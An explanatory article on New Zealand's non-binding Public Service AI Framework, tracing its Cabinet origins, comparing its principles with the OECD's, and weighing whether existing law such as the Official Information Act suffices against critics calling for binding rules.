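# New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework

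## What the framework says and where it came from

The Public Service AI Framework is a policy document on how New Zealand's government agencies should use artificial intelligence. The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), the official who leads digital policy across those agencies, published it in late January 2025 as a single page, with a longer web page explaining it. It consists of a vision, five principles that draw on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a list of laws that already apply to AI, and six headings for the GCDO's own projects. Agencies have no duty to follow the framework and face no penalty for ignoring it. The main dispute is whether non-binding guidance changes what agencies do, which depends partly on how much the GCDO asked of them.

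### The office behind it

A senior official holds the GCDO role alongside another job. For most of the role's history, the holder was the chief executive of the Department of Internal Affairs. According to the Public Service Commission's *System leader*, the holder sets digital policy and standards, works to improve agencies' investments, runs shared services, develops skills and checks that digital projects deliver. The mandate covers all government departments and the major Crown agents, which are public bodies outside the departments. When the framework came out, the GCDO was Paul James, the Secretary for Internal Affairs.

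### From interim advice to a framework

The first government-wide advice on tools like ChatGPT was narrower and more cautious than the framework. The New Zealand Government's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023), written jointly by the officials responsible for data, digital, procurement, privacy and cyber security, covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. The officials strongly recommended that agencies keep material classified SENSITIVE or above out of such tools, and keep personal information out of any tool outside the agency's own network. They advised against using generative AI in business-critical systems or public-facing channels, and recommended that agencies block access to the tools until they had applied the guidance. But they did not ban the tools, and they encouraged cautious trials.

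Sources date this advice differently. Lane Neave, a law firm, gives 26 July 2023 in *DIA Guidance on using Generative AI in the Public Sector*, while another firm, Russell McVeagh, gives September. The difference is probably because the online version, the New Zealand Government's *Managing the risks of GenAI to the public service* (2023), is marked as updated on 11 September.

Cabinet took up AI more broadly in June 2024. Judith Collins, then minister both for science, innovation and technology and for digitising government, brought a paper titled *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee. In the paper, which the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) later released, Collins proposed "a light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach" to regulating AI. New Zealand would rely on its existing laws and regulate further only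 to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks.

According to the minute of 26 June, which MBIE released with the paper, ministers agreed to a "proportionate and risk-based approach", favouring existing mechanisms over a standalone AI Act. They also agreed to promote the OECD's AI principles as a key direction for the country and to encourage agencies to adopt AI while managing its risks. They noted the GCDO's role in speeding up responsible use of AI across public services.

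The phrase "light-touch" and the test about unlocking innovation or acute risks come from the body of Collins's paper, not from the minute. The GCDO's web page for the framework presents both as things Cabinet agreed. The difference is minor, since a committee that accepts a paper's recommendations generally accepts its overall approach too, but the minute is the record of what Cabinet formally decided. Outside summaries contain a similar error. The law firm DLA Piper, in *New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework* (2025), wrote that Cabinet "adopted" the OECD principles in June 2024, when ministers had in fact agreed to promote principles New Zealand already adhered to.

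The Privacy Commissioner told Collins that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law. But the Commissioner was concerned that the proposed programme would take too long to produce a shared national approach, while organisations were making decisions about AI without clear guidance. The committee noted the concern.

The framework followed seven months later. RNZ's *Government releases artificial intelligence framework for use by public service* (2025) reported it on the afternoon of 29 January. The official announcement, the Department of Internal Affairs' *Public Service AI Framework* (2025), is dated 30 January. In it, James stressed efficiency, productivity and "practical, uptake-focused support" for agencies. RNZ reported that agencies "must" disclose how AI affects outcomes, but the GCDO's web page uses "should", which matters because the framework is non-binding.

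James also promised to refresh the 2023 advice. The new version came out later as part of the Responsible AI Guidance, a more practical set of documents for public servants. The New Zealand Government's *Overview* describes the new generative AI guidance as an update and expansion of the interim version, made in response to agency feedback.

### The page from top to bottom

The New Zealand Government's one-page *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework* is mostly headings and phrases, more like a diagram than a text. The full sentences are on the government's web page, *Public Service AI Framework*.

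The framework's overarching vision is to "adopt AI responsibly to modernise public services" and so get better results for everyone in the country. The emphasis on adoption matches the committee's decision to encourage agencies to take up AI. "Responsibly" describes how agencies should adopt AI, and nothing in the vision suggests that an agency might responsibly decide against using it.

The five principles come below it, each with a few sub-points. The table puts them next to the headings in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), using the wording in place since May 2024 (the second heading is paraphrased).

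| Framework principle | Sub-points on the one-page document | OECD heading |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive, sustainable development | Innovation; efficiency; resilience; reducing inequalities and making the transition equitable | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Human-centred values | Human oversight; privacy and data ethics; human and labour rights; democracy and the rule of law | Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy |
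| Transparency and explainability | Awareness and understanding of AI systems and interactions; explainable outcomes | Transparency and explainability |
| Safety and security | Safety by design; data protection; traceable data; risk management that covers national security | Robustness, security and safety |
| Accountability | Governance; regulatory frameworks; auditing with human oversight; growth in capability | Accountability |

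Some summaries have misreported this part of the framework. Russell McVeagh's lawyers wrote that there are six principles but listed five, perhaps with the six pillars in mind. *Govt's plan on a page for public sector AI*, from the technology industry body ITP, gave the OECD's headings instead of the framework's, including "fairness" and "robustness", which are not headings in the New Zealand document.

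The web page is more demanding than the one-page version. On the web page, the GCDO asks agencies to tell the public when they use AI systems, how the systems were developed and how they affect outcomes, "as relevant and appropriate". The web page also includes a right for public service workers to be consulted on changes to their work, and the protection of natural environments. All three are missing from the one-page version, which includes "explainable outcomes" but does not mention publishing anything.

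The next block, on policy context, lists seven statutes that already apply to AI, followed by "and others". Four of them protect people's rights: the Privacy Act, the Human Rights Act, the Bill of Rights Act and the Official Information Act, which gives people a right to government information. The other three deal with copyright, public records and the public service itself. A separate entry on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, refers to the public service's commitments and to Māori views of AI "for ethics, bias and data". This is the only mention of bias on the single page. Another entry contains a promise to take a coordinated look at policies that help or hinder the adoption of AI.

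After eighteen months of drafting, the web page mentions the Treaty only as an item in its list of laws and gives no specific advice on it. The 2023 interim advice recommended that agencies work with iwi (tribes) wherever generative AI might use Māori data or affect services to Māori. It also warned that Māori could face a higher risk of biased results. Collins's paper was more guarded, saying that the Crown "may have" Treaty obligations arising from AI.

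The six pillars are headings for the GCDO's own work programme, the set of central projects meant to help agencies adopt AI. They are not a second set of rules for agencies, though they can look like one. The two versions differ in wording, as this paraphrase shows.

| Pillar | One-page document | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Ensure human accountability for inclusive use of data and AI | Support transparency and human accountability |
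| Innovation | Develop pathways for safe innovation by agencies | Provide pathways for safe testing and innovation |
| Guardrails | Support safe and trustworthy use of AI and its data | Enable safe and responsible use |
| Social licence | Understand how to build public trust and worker engagement | Ensure that the public and public servants have trust and confidence |
| Capability | Build internal and external capability, and safety by design | Build internal and external knowledge and skills |
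| Global voice | Build a reputation as a trusted partner | Ensure that other countries see New Zealand as a trusted AI partner |

Most of these differences are harmless, except the one about social licence, which means public acceptance of a practice beyond its being legal. In one version, the GCDO promises to "understand how to build" trust, a research task it could finish with surveys and interviews. In the other, it promises to ensure that New Zealanders have trust, but no government office controls public opinion. Neither version includes a measure of trust, so readers can't tell from the text whether the GCDO has kept either promise.

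The page ends with the intended outcome, a public service that models best practice in AI and by doing so helps the wider community and economy.

### What New Zealand changed in the OECD's principles

The OECD's member countries adopted the Recommendation in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by the 2024 revision, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024). It contains five values-based principles for everyone who builds or runs AI, and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. The GCDO used the five principles to "inform" the framework's own, but changed a fair amount.

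The GCDO's version of the first principle focuses more on administration than the OECD's original. The GCDO replaced "well-being" with innovation, efficiency and resilience, removing it from both the heading and the explanation. It also dropped the OECD's aims of enhancing creativity and including underrepresented populations. Much of the rest stayed almost word for word, including the aim of reducing economic, social and gender inequalities, and the GCDO added a line about unequal access to technology.

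The word "fairness" does not appear in any of the five principles. The second principle covers non-discrimination, equality, dignity and privacy, but omits fairness, diversity and social justice, which are also on the OECD's list. The omission of fairness matters because non-discrimination can't fully substitute for it. An agency could run a system that treats men and women, or Māori and Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent), exactly alike but still treats a particular person unfairly, for example by relying on a record that is ten years out of date. The omission is also odd because New Zealand agencies had already promised in the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment from 2020, to use algorithms fairly.

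Dropping "robustness" changed what the principle requires. The OECD's principle says AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, under misuse and in adverse conditions. The GCDO kept these conditions but says instead that systems should minimise risks to safety and security. The word "robust" now appears only as a description of risk management. A chatbot that gives people wrong information about their tax would fail the OECD's test, even though it may endanger nobody and leak nothing. The GCDO names inaccuracy as a danger to public services on the same web page, yet none of the five principles requires a system to be accurate.

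On transparency, the GCDO was more specific than the OECD in one way, because it listed what agencies should disclose to the public. But the OECD also wants people harmed by an AI system to get enough information to challenge its output, whereas the framework's principle covers only helping people understand how the outcome came about. New Zealanders have other ways to contest an official decision, but an agency could follow the principle fully without telling anyone how to object.

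The GCDO added to the OECD's principle on accountability. It lists reporting, auditing "and/or independent reviews", and oversight at every stage by people with suitable authority and skill, whereas the OECD's text doesn't mention audits. The GCDO also added a right for staff to be consulted; the OECD's principle refers only to internationally recognised labour rights.

Some of the mismatch may arise because the framework draws on an older OECD text. The OECD moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle in 2024, but the framework keeps them under safety and security. "Human-centred values" is the first half of the OECD's pre-2024 heading, "Human-centred values and fairness". The framework also lacks the 2024 additions on misinformation and on the means to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. Yet the web page uses the OECD's revised definition of AI from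 November 2023, and an appendix to Collins's paper had set out the 2024 headings. The drafters seem to have combined a current definition with the 2019 principles, which would explain the placement of traceability and risk management and the absence of the 2024 additions. It would not explain why fairness, robustness, well-being and the right to challenge are missing, because the 2019 text included them all.

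### Who should use it, and for what

The framework applies to "all forms of AI" in New Zealand public services. Under the OECD definition, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes a model that scores benefit claims for fraud as well as a chatbot, so the framework covers much more than the 2023 interim advice. The GCDO wrote it for leaders, decision-makers, practitioners and "influencers" of AI inside agencies, not for the public, although the public is meant to benefit from it.

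On the web page, the GCDO encourages agencies to align with the framework, "however it's not binding". The single page has no such notice. The GCDO suggests that agencies check AI projects against the principles during design and implementation, draw on the framework when they write their own AI policies, use it to plan staff training, and assess AI initiatives against it. There is no deadline for any of this, and no named body to check whether it happens.

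The OECD's Recommendation is not legally binding either, but governments that sign up make a political commitment to it, and an OECD committee must report periodically on how they are carrying it out. The framework has no equivalent arrangement for agencies.

### The strategy above it and the agency around it

When the GCDO published the framework, its web page placed it within a National AI Strategy that was not launched until five months later. Cabinet considered the strategy on 30 June 2025, according to the minute in MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), and the government launched it on 8 July under the title "Investing with Confidence". The strategy deals mainly with the use of AI across the economy. RNZ (2025) reported that businesses were enthusiastic, while critics complained that it was "worryingly light" on ethics. In the accompanying Cabinet paper, also in *Going for Growth*, ministers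 described the strategy as adding detail to the June 2024 decision, from which the framework also came, and they built it around the same OECD principles.

The office that wrote the framework has since moved. In December 2025 Collins proposed shifting most of the GCDO's functions from Internal Affairs to the Public Service Commission, the central agency that oversees the public service, as part of a drive to cut the cost of government technology. The Cabinet paper, the Public Service Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government* (2026), provided for a new chief executive for digital government who would also be the GCDO. These functions moved on 1 April 2026 to a new body inside the Commission, the Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA), according to the New Zealand Government's *Government Digital Delivery Agency established*. But the Public Service Commission's *System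 leads* lists the GCDO as Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, who also leads the GDDA. A later version of the framework's web page has a new contact address and a line about the launch of the strategy, but the sentence stating that the framework is not binding is unchanged.

The GDDA has had a difficult start. Roche commissioned a three-week review of it, and the resulting report, *Delivering Digital Government* (Littlewood, Gray and Crockett, 2026), described "a weak central digital function" that agencies did not regard as the expert support they needed. The reviewers were mainly concerned with technology spending, and much of their criticism covers the years when the function was still at Internal Affairs. They recommended that the GDDA hand project delivery to other agencies and keep to strategy, standards, assurance, procurement and skills. In November 2026 the Public Service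 Association, the public servants' union, said that the Commission had proposed cutting the GDDA's permanent roles from 158, of which 24 were vacant, to 113. The union said in NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026) that the agency would stop delivering services and focus on advice and guidance. The framework is guidance, so it would become more central to the GDDA's work, with fewer staff to promote it. Consultation closed on 2 December, and the Commission does not expect to have the final structure in place until mid-April 2027.

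## The case for voluntary guidance under existing law

The government's case for non-binding guidance starts from the law that public agencies must already obey. An agency that uses AI to help decide who gets a grant must still protect the applicant's privacy, keep records and give reasons on request. If those duties already cover the serious risks, a binding AI code would mostly repeat them, and agencies need the GCDO to help them apply the existing law.

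### Why ministers preferred guidance

Collins set out the reasoning in the 2024 Cabinet paper that MBIE released. New Zealand's laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights are largely "principles-based and technology neutral", so they apply whether a person or a computer does the work, and Parliament can amend them if AI exposes a gap. AI also has too many uses for a single set of rules. Collins argued that regulating "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" could be too broad in many contexts and harm productivity. If a risk did need a response, ministers could first use quicker tools, such as voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements.

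Guidance on a web page is quicker and easier to change than a statute. A statute built on the OECD's 2019 definition of AI, for example, would have needed amending when the definition changed in 2023. In a GCDO survey in late 2023, agencies had also asked for support with privacy, security, ethics and bias.

But the need for speed only counts against an Act of Parliament, and rules can bind agencies without one. Cabinet already requires agencies to follow web standards that the GCDO maintains, and the government's chief information security officer issues mandatory security requirements. Officials can presumably revise these without going to Parliament, and Cabinet could have made the framework mandatory in the same way.

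Some of the case for a light touch is about businesses. In MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, part of the 2025 strategy, the government promised "stable and enabling policy" because some firms are cautious about AI while they are unsure what rules may come. Agencies are in a different position because the government can tell them what rules to expect.

The Privacy Commissioner also saw no need yet for an AI law, but wanted officials to settle quickly how existing laws apply to AI, so that they could see whether those laws needed strengthening. According to the minute released by MBIE, the committee recorded only that agencies "may consider" the question as part of later work. Ministers were therefore relying on existing law before officials had worked out how it applied to AI.

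### What the Official Information Act requires

*Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) concludes that the right basic laws are already in place, at least for government systems, but finds the guidance on top of those laws fragmented. The paper draws on Johniel Bocacao's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington. Bocacao also works for the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public injury insurer, whose use of AI the paper praises. However, Andrew Lensen co-wrote in September 2025 a call for Parliament to regulate AI, so the paper is not the work of people who oppose regulation in general.

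Supporters of voluntary guidance rely most on the Official Information Act (OIA). Section 22 gives people a right to documents containing the rules an agency uses to make decisions affecting individuals. Section 23 gives a person affected by a decision the right to know the reasons for it. Agencies have fewer grounds for refusing these requests than ordinary OIA requests.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about agencies, oversees both rights. A senior adviser explained how they apply to AI in a February 2026 letter to Bocacao, *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (Office of the Ombudsman, 2026). To comply with section 22, an agency may need a clear record of the parameters or instructions it gave the system, and must be able to produce the documents for someone affected by the result. For a tool built on a language model, that would presumably include the standing instructions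 on how to assess a case.

Section 23 is more demanding. It applies when a decision or recommendation is about the requester in particular and directly affects their rights or interests, provided they ask within a reasonable time. The agency must then write a statement containing:

- its findings on the material facts, meaning the facts that support the decision
- a reference to the information behind those findings, with some exceptions
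- its actual reasons at the time, not a justification it thought of later.

These duties apply whether AI made the decision or only helped. If an official relied on AI, the agency should explain what the tool did, what parameters it had and how it influenced the result.

### A refused grant

Suppose a woman applies for a home-repair grant. The agency's AI tool reads her bank statements and reports $200 a week of undeclared income. A case officer accepts the report, finds that her income is over the limit and declines the application, and the woman asks why.

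The agency must state that it found payments of $200 a week between March and June and treated them as income, and it must refer to the bank statements and anything else it relied on. It must then explain how those facts led to the refusal. In this case, the officer added the payments to her wages and the total exceeded the limit in the grant policy. The agency should also explain that the tool picked out the payments and classified them as income, and that the officer accepted this. "Our system flagged your application" would not be an adequate answer. She can separately ask for the tool's instructions under section 22.

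Suppose the payments came from her brother, who was repaying a loan. With a proper statement, she can see the mistake and challenge it. If the agency kept only a risk score, neither she nor the officer could find the mistake. Asking the tool for an explanation afterwards wouldn't fix this, because it would generate a plausible new text that might have little to do with how it reached the original result.

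Bocacao and colleagues go further, arguing that no mainstream generative AI tool that reaches its own conclusions can give the faithful explanation that section 23 may require. Some tools write out their reasoning step by step, but those steps may not match the computations that produced the answer. By contrast, ACC's model for accepting simple injury claims uses logistic regression, a formula that combines weighted factors, so staff can trace how each factor affected the result.

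This reading is stricter than that of the Ombudsman's office, which asked for the "real" reasoning behind a decision but did not rule out any type of system. No one expects human officials to account for what happened in their brains, either. An agency might satisfy the Ombudsman with a system that, before reaching a result, had to record its facts, its sources and the rule it was applying. The claim that section 23 excludes generative AI from making such decisions is reasonable, but it isn't settled law.

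Bocacao and colleagues seem too relaxed about generative AI that summarises evidence for a human decision-maker. They classify it as "administrative", a category for tools that do not directly affect anyone's rights. But the tool in the grant example summarised evidence in roughly this way, and the mistake began there. The Ombudsman's office wants agencies to record both the facts that an AI tool picks out and the information it processed.

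The government's own guidance for regulators is closer to the Ombudsman's position. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) tells regulators to document AI's role in any decision, be able to explain it, and leave decisions affecting people's rights to authorised people. The ministry warned that having a human in the process is not enough, because reviewers can get used to accepting a tool's output without checking it. The guidance supplements the framework by turning a general principle about explanation into instructions for a particular kind of work, which is something voluntary guidance can do well.

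### Personal information and public records

The Privacy Act 2020 contains thirteen principles on personal information. An agency must have a lawful and necessary purpose for collecting it, keep it secure, and generally not use it for anything else. People can ask to see their information and have it corrected. Bocacao and colleagues point out that a prediction about someone is also personal information, so the woman in the example could ask the agency to correct the claim that she had undeclared income. An agency that wants to train a model on old case files also has to ask whether the training is directly related to the purpose it collected them for. The Act makes an exception for research and statistics that do not identify anyone.

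The Act also requires agencies to check that personal information is accurate before using it. This requirement partly fills the gap on accuracy in the framework's principles, but it covers only information about identifiable people, not general advice from a chatbot.

The Public Records Act 2005 makes the other rights workable, because an agency can't later give its reasons for a decision if it kept no record of them when it decided. Agencies must create and maintain full and accurate records of their affairs, including work they contract out, and can't destroy them without the Chief Archivist's authority. AI-generated information counts as a public record. In the grant case, the agency would probably need to keep the documents the tool processed, its instructions and output, and the officer's notes.

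None of these duties requires the agency to tell the woman, without being asked, that it used AI. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not address automated decision-making, according to *AI In The Machine*, a note by the law firm Buddle Findlay. From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by its Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs and personal information to make or support decisions that could significantly affect people. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has adopted its own standard, which appears in the New Zealand Gazette and requires the ministry to publish which decisions it automates and provide a contact for complaints. Other agencies could do the same, but these laws do not require it.

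### When automation needs its own law

Many Acts assign a decision to a particular person, typically a chief executive. If a computer makes the decision instead, that person has not made it, and someone could challenge it as invalid. Parliament therefore has to provide that the computer's decision counts as that person's.

Bocacao and colleagues describe a pattern that Acts allowing automated decisions tend to follow. The Act specifies which decisions the agency may automate. The system must perform with "reasonable reliability", a human alternative must be available, and the agency must consult the Privacy Commissioner. A person may replace an automated decision that is clearly wrong.

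These safeguards are useful, but whether they apply depends on the wording of the original Act, not on how much is at stake. The law assigns most of ACC's decisions to "the Corporation" rather than a named official, so ACC can automatically accept claims without a provision authorising automation. It may need one to automate decisions reserved for qualified assessors, such as what rehabilitation support someone needs. Parliament can also write such a provision very broadly, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* argues that it did so in the 2026 welfare automation law.

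### Can existing law do the job?

An agency remains responsible for errors caused by the design of a system it adopts, according to *Automation under review*, a note by the law firm Simpson Grierson on a Court of Appeal decision. The Ombudsman can also investigate a decision, compel people to hand over documents, and find that the agency acted unreasonably, unlawfully or wrongly. In the February letter, the Ombudsman's office put the onus on the agency to show that its decision was sound.

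But these remedies mostly come after the harm, and often only if someone suspects a problem and complains. They also depend on an official information system that AI is straining. In October 2026 the Ombudsman's office published guidance for requesters, complainants and agencies (Office of the Ombudsman, *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information*, 2026). Chief Ombudsman John Allen said that many more people were using AI to write requests, which was "putting pressure on the entire official information system". Central government agencies, excluding Police and Defence, completed over 87,000 requests in the last financial year.

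Allen said agencies could use AI to write a first draft of a response or suggest redactions, but ministers and agencies "remain accountable for any decisions made on official information requests", whatever technology they use. This statement covers only how agencies handle these requests. The February letter is the better source on the wider duty to explain AI-assisted decisions.

In April 2026, more than a year after the framework was released, the Minister of Justice asked the Law Commission (2026) to review the legal issues around automated decision-making by government. The Commission said New Zealand had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should do this lawfully and consistently. Bocacao and colleagues could still be right that the basic duties exist, because a duty can apply to AI without anyone having explained how to meet it. But the review covers much the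 same uncertainty that the Privacy Commissioner in 2024 wanted officials to resolve quickly.

### Support from a Māori data expert

Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert in AI and data governance, welcomed the framework a week after its release. In *My View*, Taiuru (2025) supported making it "opt in" and opposed a standalone AI Act, saying that such an Act would discriminate against Māori and probably hinder AI development. Taiuru had argued the point about discrimination in an earlier post and did not repeat the argument in *My View*.

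Taiuru also liked the short Treaty entry on the single page. Government documents often recognise only iwi, but this one refers to "Māori views", which Taiuru took to include the many Māori whom tribal bodies do not represent. Taiuru called the entry "an added layer of protection". One line may not offer much protection when agencies are free to ignore the document, though the Treaty commitments it refers to exist independently of the framework.

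Taiuru warned that any government claiming social licence is "dangerous for the general population", but thought the other pillars, especially guardrails, made the risk acceptable. Taiuru also thought the GCDO had not incorporated the Algorithm Charter, despite listing it as an influence. Taiuru considered the Charter tokenistic towards Māori and noted that Police, ACC, Corrections and the Ministry of Social Development had signed it and later faced public accusations of discrimination against Māori, Pasifika and other minorities. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Taiuru's support for an opt-in framework, because the Charter was voluntary too. Taiuru's answer was that Māori, civil society and the AI industry would have to monitor how agencies put the framework into practice.

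### The work programme to 2027

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) meant the framework to take effect more through central projects than through agencies reading the principles. When the framework came out, James said in the Department of Internal Affairs announcement that the work programme would build knowledge and skills "to enable safe innovation". The GCDO later published a plan with 15 initiatives in four focus areas. Four initiatives provide common tools, two deal with safe and responsible AI, five with customers and partnerships, and four with the workforce. The one-page version, *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*, adds a line for leading the programme and advising ministers.

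The focus areas do not match the framework's six pillars. The table lists each initiative under the pillar it fits best, though several could fit under more than one.

| Pillar | Initiatives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Annual survey of AI use | 1 |
| Innovation | Central hub for registers and tools; accelerator lab; sandbox for trials; AI section in the procurement marketplace; Govt.nz assistant; supplier partnerships | 6 |
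| Guardrails | Assurance model; safety and security certification | 2 |
| Social licence | None | 0 |
| Capability | Executive training; practitioner training; marketplace for training; community of practice; public service AI event | 5 |
| Global voice | International collaboration | 1 |

Eleven of the 15 initiatives are about innovation or capability, which fits the programme's stated aim of accelerating uptake. Few are about governance, even counting the central hub and the assurance model. Social licence has no initiative of its own. None of the 15 deliverables is a public consultation or a measure of public trust, although the GCDO wrote that the safe and responsible AI projects would maintain trust and embed Māori views, transparency and fairness. The hub is for agencies to share resources, so it would help social licence only if the GCDO opened its registers to the public.

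### What the GCDO has delivered

By June 2026, the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) had a Public Service AI Toolkit listed on its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page to help agencies plan for, adopt and manage AI. The GCDO had also published research on how agencies use AI and appointed an AI Expert Advisory Panel. The panel can offer advice but, as Bocacao and colleagues noted, has no oversight powers. The programme also promises "refreshed" training for executives and practitioners, but it is unclear whether staff have received it.

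The most important omission is the assurance model, which is supposed to give agencies a standard way to check that an AI system is well designed and that someone is managing its risks. Collins promised one in the June 2024 Cabinet paper, but two years later the GCDO's page did not list it. The published toolkit may partly overlap with the model, since the GCDO planned the model together with a toolkit. According to Bocacao and colleagues, the GCDO has committed to delivering the model and a central register of AI systems by 2027.

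The delay matters because the argument from existing law depends on agencies knowing which rules apply and checking that they follow them. Jackson, Dobbie and colleagues advised Internal Affairs on the design of the model in *Scoping an AI assurance regime*. They found that existing laws and guidelines covered human oversight, privacy, ethics and human rights almost everywhere, but covered governance structures and staff capability less consistently. They still thought these mechanisms were unlikely to be enough, because the rules formed a "complex mosaic" and agencies would probably miss some of them without a single assurance framework. They also suggested a public register of every government use of AI and how well it performed, as a further safeguard for public confidence.

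## Objections: too vague, too weak or too slow

Few critics object to the framework's principles. Some think the text is too vague for agencies to apply, and others doubt that non-binding guidance will restrain anyone. Senior ministers and officials worry instead that agencies are adopting AI too slowly.

### Undefined terms

ITP reported that Frith Tweedie, director of the consultancy Simply Privacy, welcomed the framework but called it "sorely lacking in much-needed detail". The GCDO repeatedly asks agencies to adopt AI "responsibly" without explaining what that involves. Tweedie found "safe" just as unclear, because some people in AI use it to mean preventing catastrophes, while others also include harms such as discrimination.

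Suppose a tool for sorting housing applications is secure and leaks no data, but ranks Māori applicants below other people with the same needs. Whether the tool is "safe" depends on which meaning of the word the agency picks. The ambiguity does little harm in this case, because the framework covers discrimination under a separate principle and the Human Rights Act also applies. "Responsibly" is a bigger problem, because an agency can't tell from the framework how accurate a tool should be, or who should approve it, before using it would count as responsible.

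Tweedie also said that the framework left out AI literacy, which is only partly right. The framework doesn't use the phrase, but capability is one of its six pillars, and on the New Zealand Government's web page the GCDO suggests using the framework to plan staff training. However, the GCDO doesn't explain what staff should know.

Tweedie has since become an outside adviser to the GCDO. The Department of Internal Affairs lists Tweedie, still as director of Simply Privacy, on the AI Expert Advisory Panel, which may be asked for technical analysis or peer review.

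### Guidance that does not follow the framework

One reply to Tweedie is that a one-page strategy is the wrong place for detail. Bocacao and colleagues largely agree, and in their chapter *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework* they call the framework (PSAIF) fit for purpose as a strategy. Agencies are supposed to find the practical detail in the Responsible AI Guidance (RAIG).

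The GCDO released the framework and the guidance on generative AI together, but organised the guidance around the OECD's principles instead of the framework's own. Agencies therefore have to work out for themselves which advice belongs to which of the framework's principles.

Bocacao and colleagues also found that the guidance does not mention the Treaty of Waitangi or social licence, both of which the GCDO had put in the framework. Nor does it explain agencies' duties under the Official Information Act, although the case for voluntary guidance depends largely on those duties. MBIE's guidance for businesses has fuller advice on Māori data, even though the Crown has formal Treaty commitments and businesses do not.

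Knobel (2026), in *Does the Responsible AI Guidance Adequately Protect Māori*, rated the guidance "silent" or "poor" on all five of the paper's Treaty criteria. Knobel lists a Treaty commitment among the guidance's principles, whereas Bocacao and colleagues found no mention of the Treaty. Knobel also dates the guidance to 2022, about three years too early, so Bocacao and colleagues are probably more reliable on what it contains. Bocacao and colleagues agree with Knobel that the guidance offers Māori little.

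### The proposal for a single manual

Bocacao and colleagues want the government to combine its technical advice into a New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual. Their model is the government's information security manual, which lists specific measures for reducing risk, called controls. Some controls are mandatory. Agencies can skip a recommended control, but they must record the decision and accept the remaining risk. A certification process then checks the system as a whole.

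An AI manual on this model might, for example, require an agency to test the housing tool's error rates for different groups before using it, and recommend that outside experts repeat the test each year. An agency that skipped the yearly test would have to explain why in writing. The manual would also include the assurance model and safety certification that the GCDO has promised.

The proposal would make the guidance less vague and make part of it binding. Bocacao and colleagues think the existing laws are sufficient, but they also think agencies should have to follow some of the advice on how to comply with them. Their argument therefore gives only limited support to an entirely optional framework.

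### What happened to the Algorithm Charter

New Zealand has already tried a voluntary approach with the Algorithm Charter of 2020. The Charter was arguably a stronger commitment than the framework, because agencies signed it publicly.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter in 2021 and supported its aims, but found that agencies' public reporting on algorithms was "fragmented and incomplete". Bocacao and colleagues sorted the review's suggestions for change into seven groups and looked for progress on each:

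- The government had completed two, by publishing tools for assessing risk and setting up a forum where agencies share experience.
- Two had advanced mainly through work outside the agencies leading the Charter. These covered guidance on working with Māori, and technical resources on bias and human oversight.
- They found no public evidence of progress on the other three, which were measuring public trust, considering an oversight body and creating an annual register of algorithms, apart from the GCDO's promise of a central AI register.

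The risk tools include an algorithm impact assessment, which Tweedie wrote and the government released in December 2023. More than two years later, Bocacao and colleagues reported that no agency had published a completed assessment. They also reported that agencies introducing AI tools had carried out only privacy impact assessments, which suggests that agencies had not completed algorithm assessments and kept them private. A privacy assessment could miss other problems, such as bad advice from a tool that handles personal information lawfully.

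Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is mandatory. It requires federal agencies to publish their impact assessments, sets out what counts as a sufficient explanation, and specifies which systems need expert review. The Canadian government has reviewed it four times. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter is broader in some ways, since signatories also promise to engage with affected communities and include an indigenous perspective, which Canada does not always require. The comparison suggests that agencies are more likely to publish assessments when they have to, but it can't show whether Canada's systems are fairer.

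### The open letter and the whitepaper

On 1 September 2025, more than 20 AI experts published an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins. According to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*, they asked for binding regulation and a national body to oversee AI.

Several of them explained their views in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*. Lensen, who co-wrote the letter, suggested that New Zealand start from the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for riskier uses, and simplify it. Chris McGavin, another co-author, said a spell checker should face far fewer requirements than a facial recognition tool.

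One signatory, Michael Daubs, had worked on digital policy at Internal Affairs while officials were developing the framework. He was there from September 2023 until January 2025, the month the department released it. Daubs warned that, despite voluntary guidelines, talk of productivity might prove "too alluring for companies and even government agencies to ignore".

Lensen and Alistair Knott both signed the letter and later co-wrote, with Bocacao, a whitepaper that finds existing law adequate for government AI. The two documents are mostly compatible because they differ in scope. The letter deals with AI across the whole country, including deepfakes, fraud and its use by private companies, which do not have to give reasons for their decisions under the Official Information Act. The whitepaper supports the call to regulate these broader harms and applies its own finding only to government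 systems.

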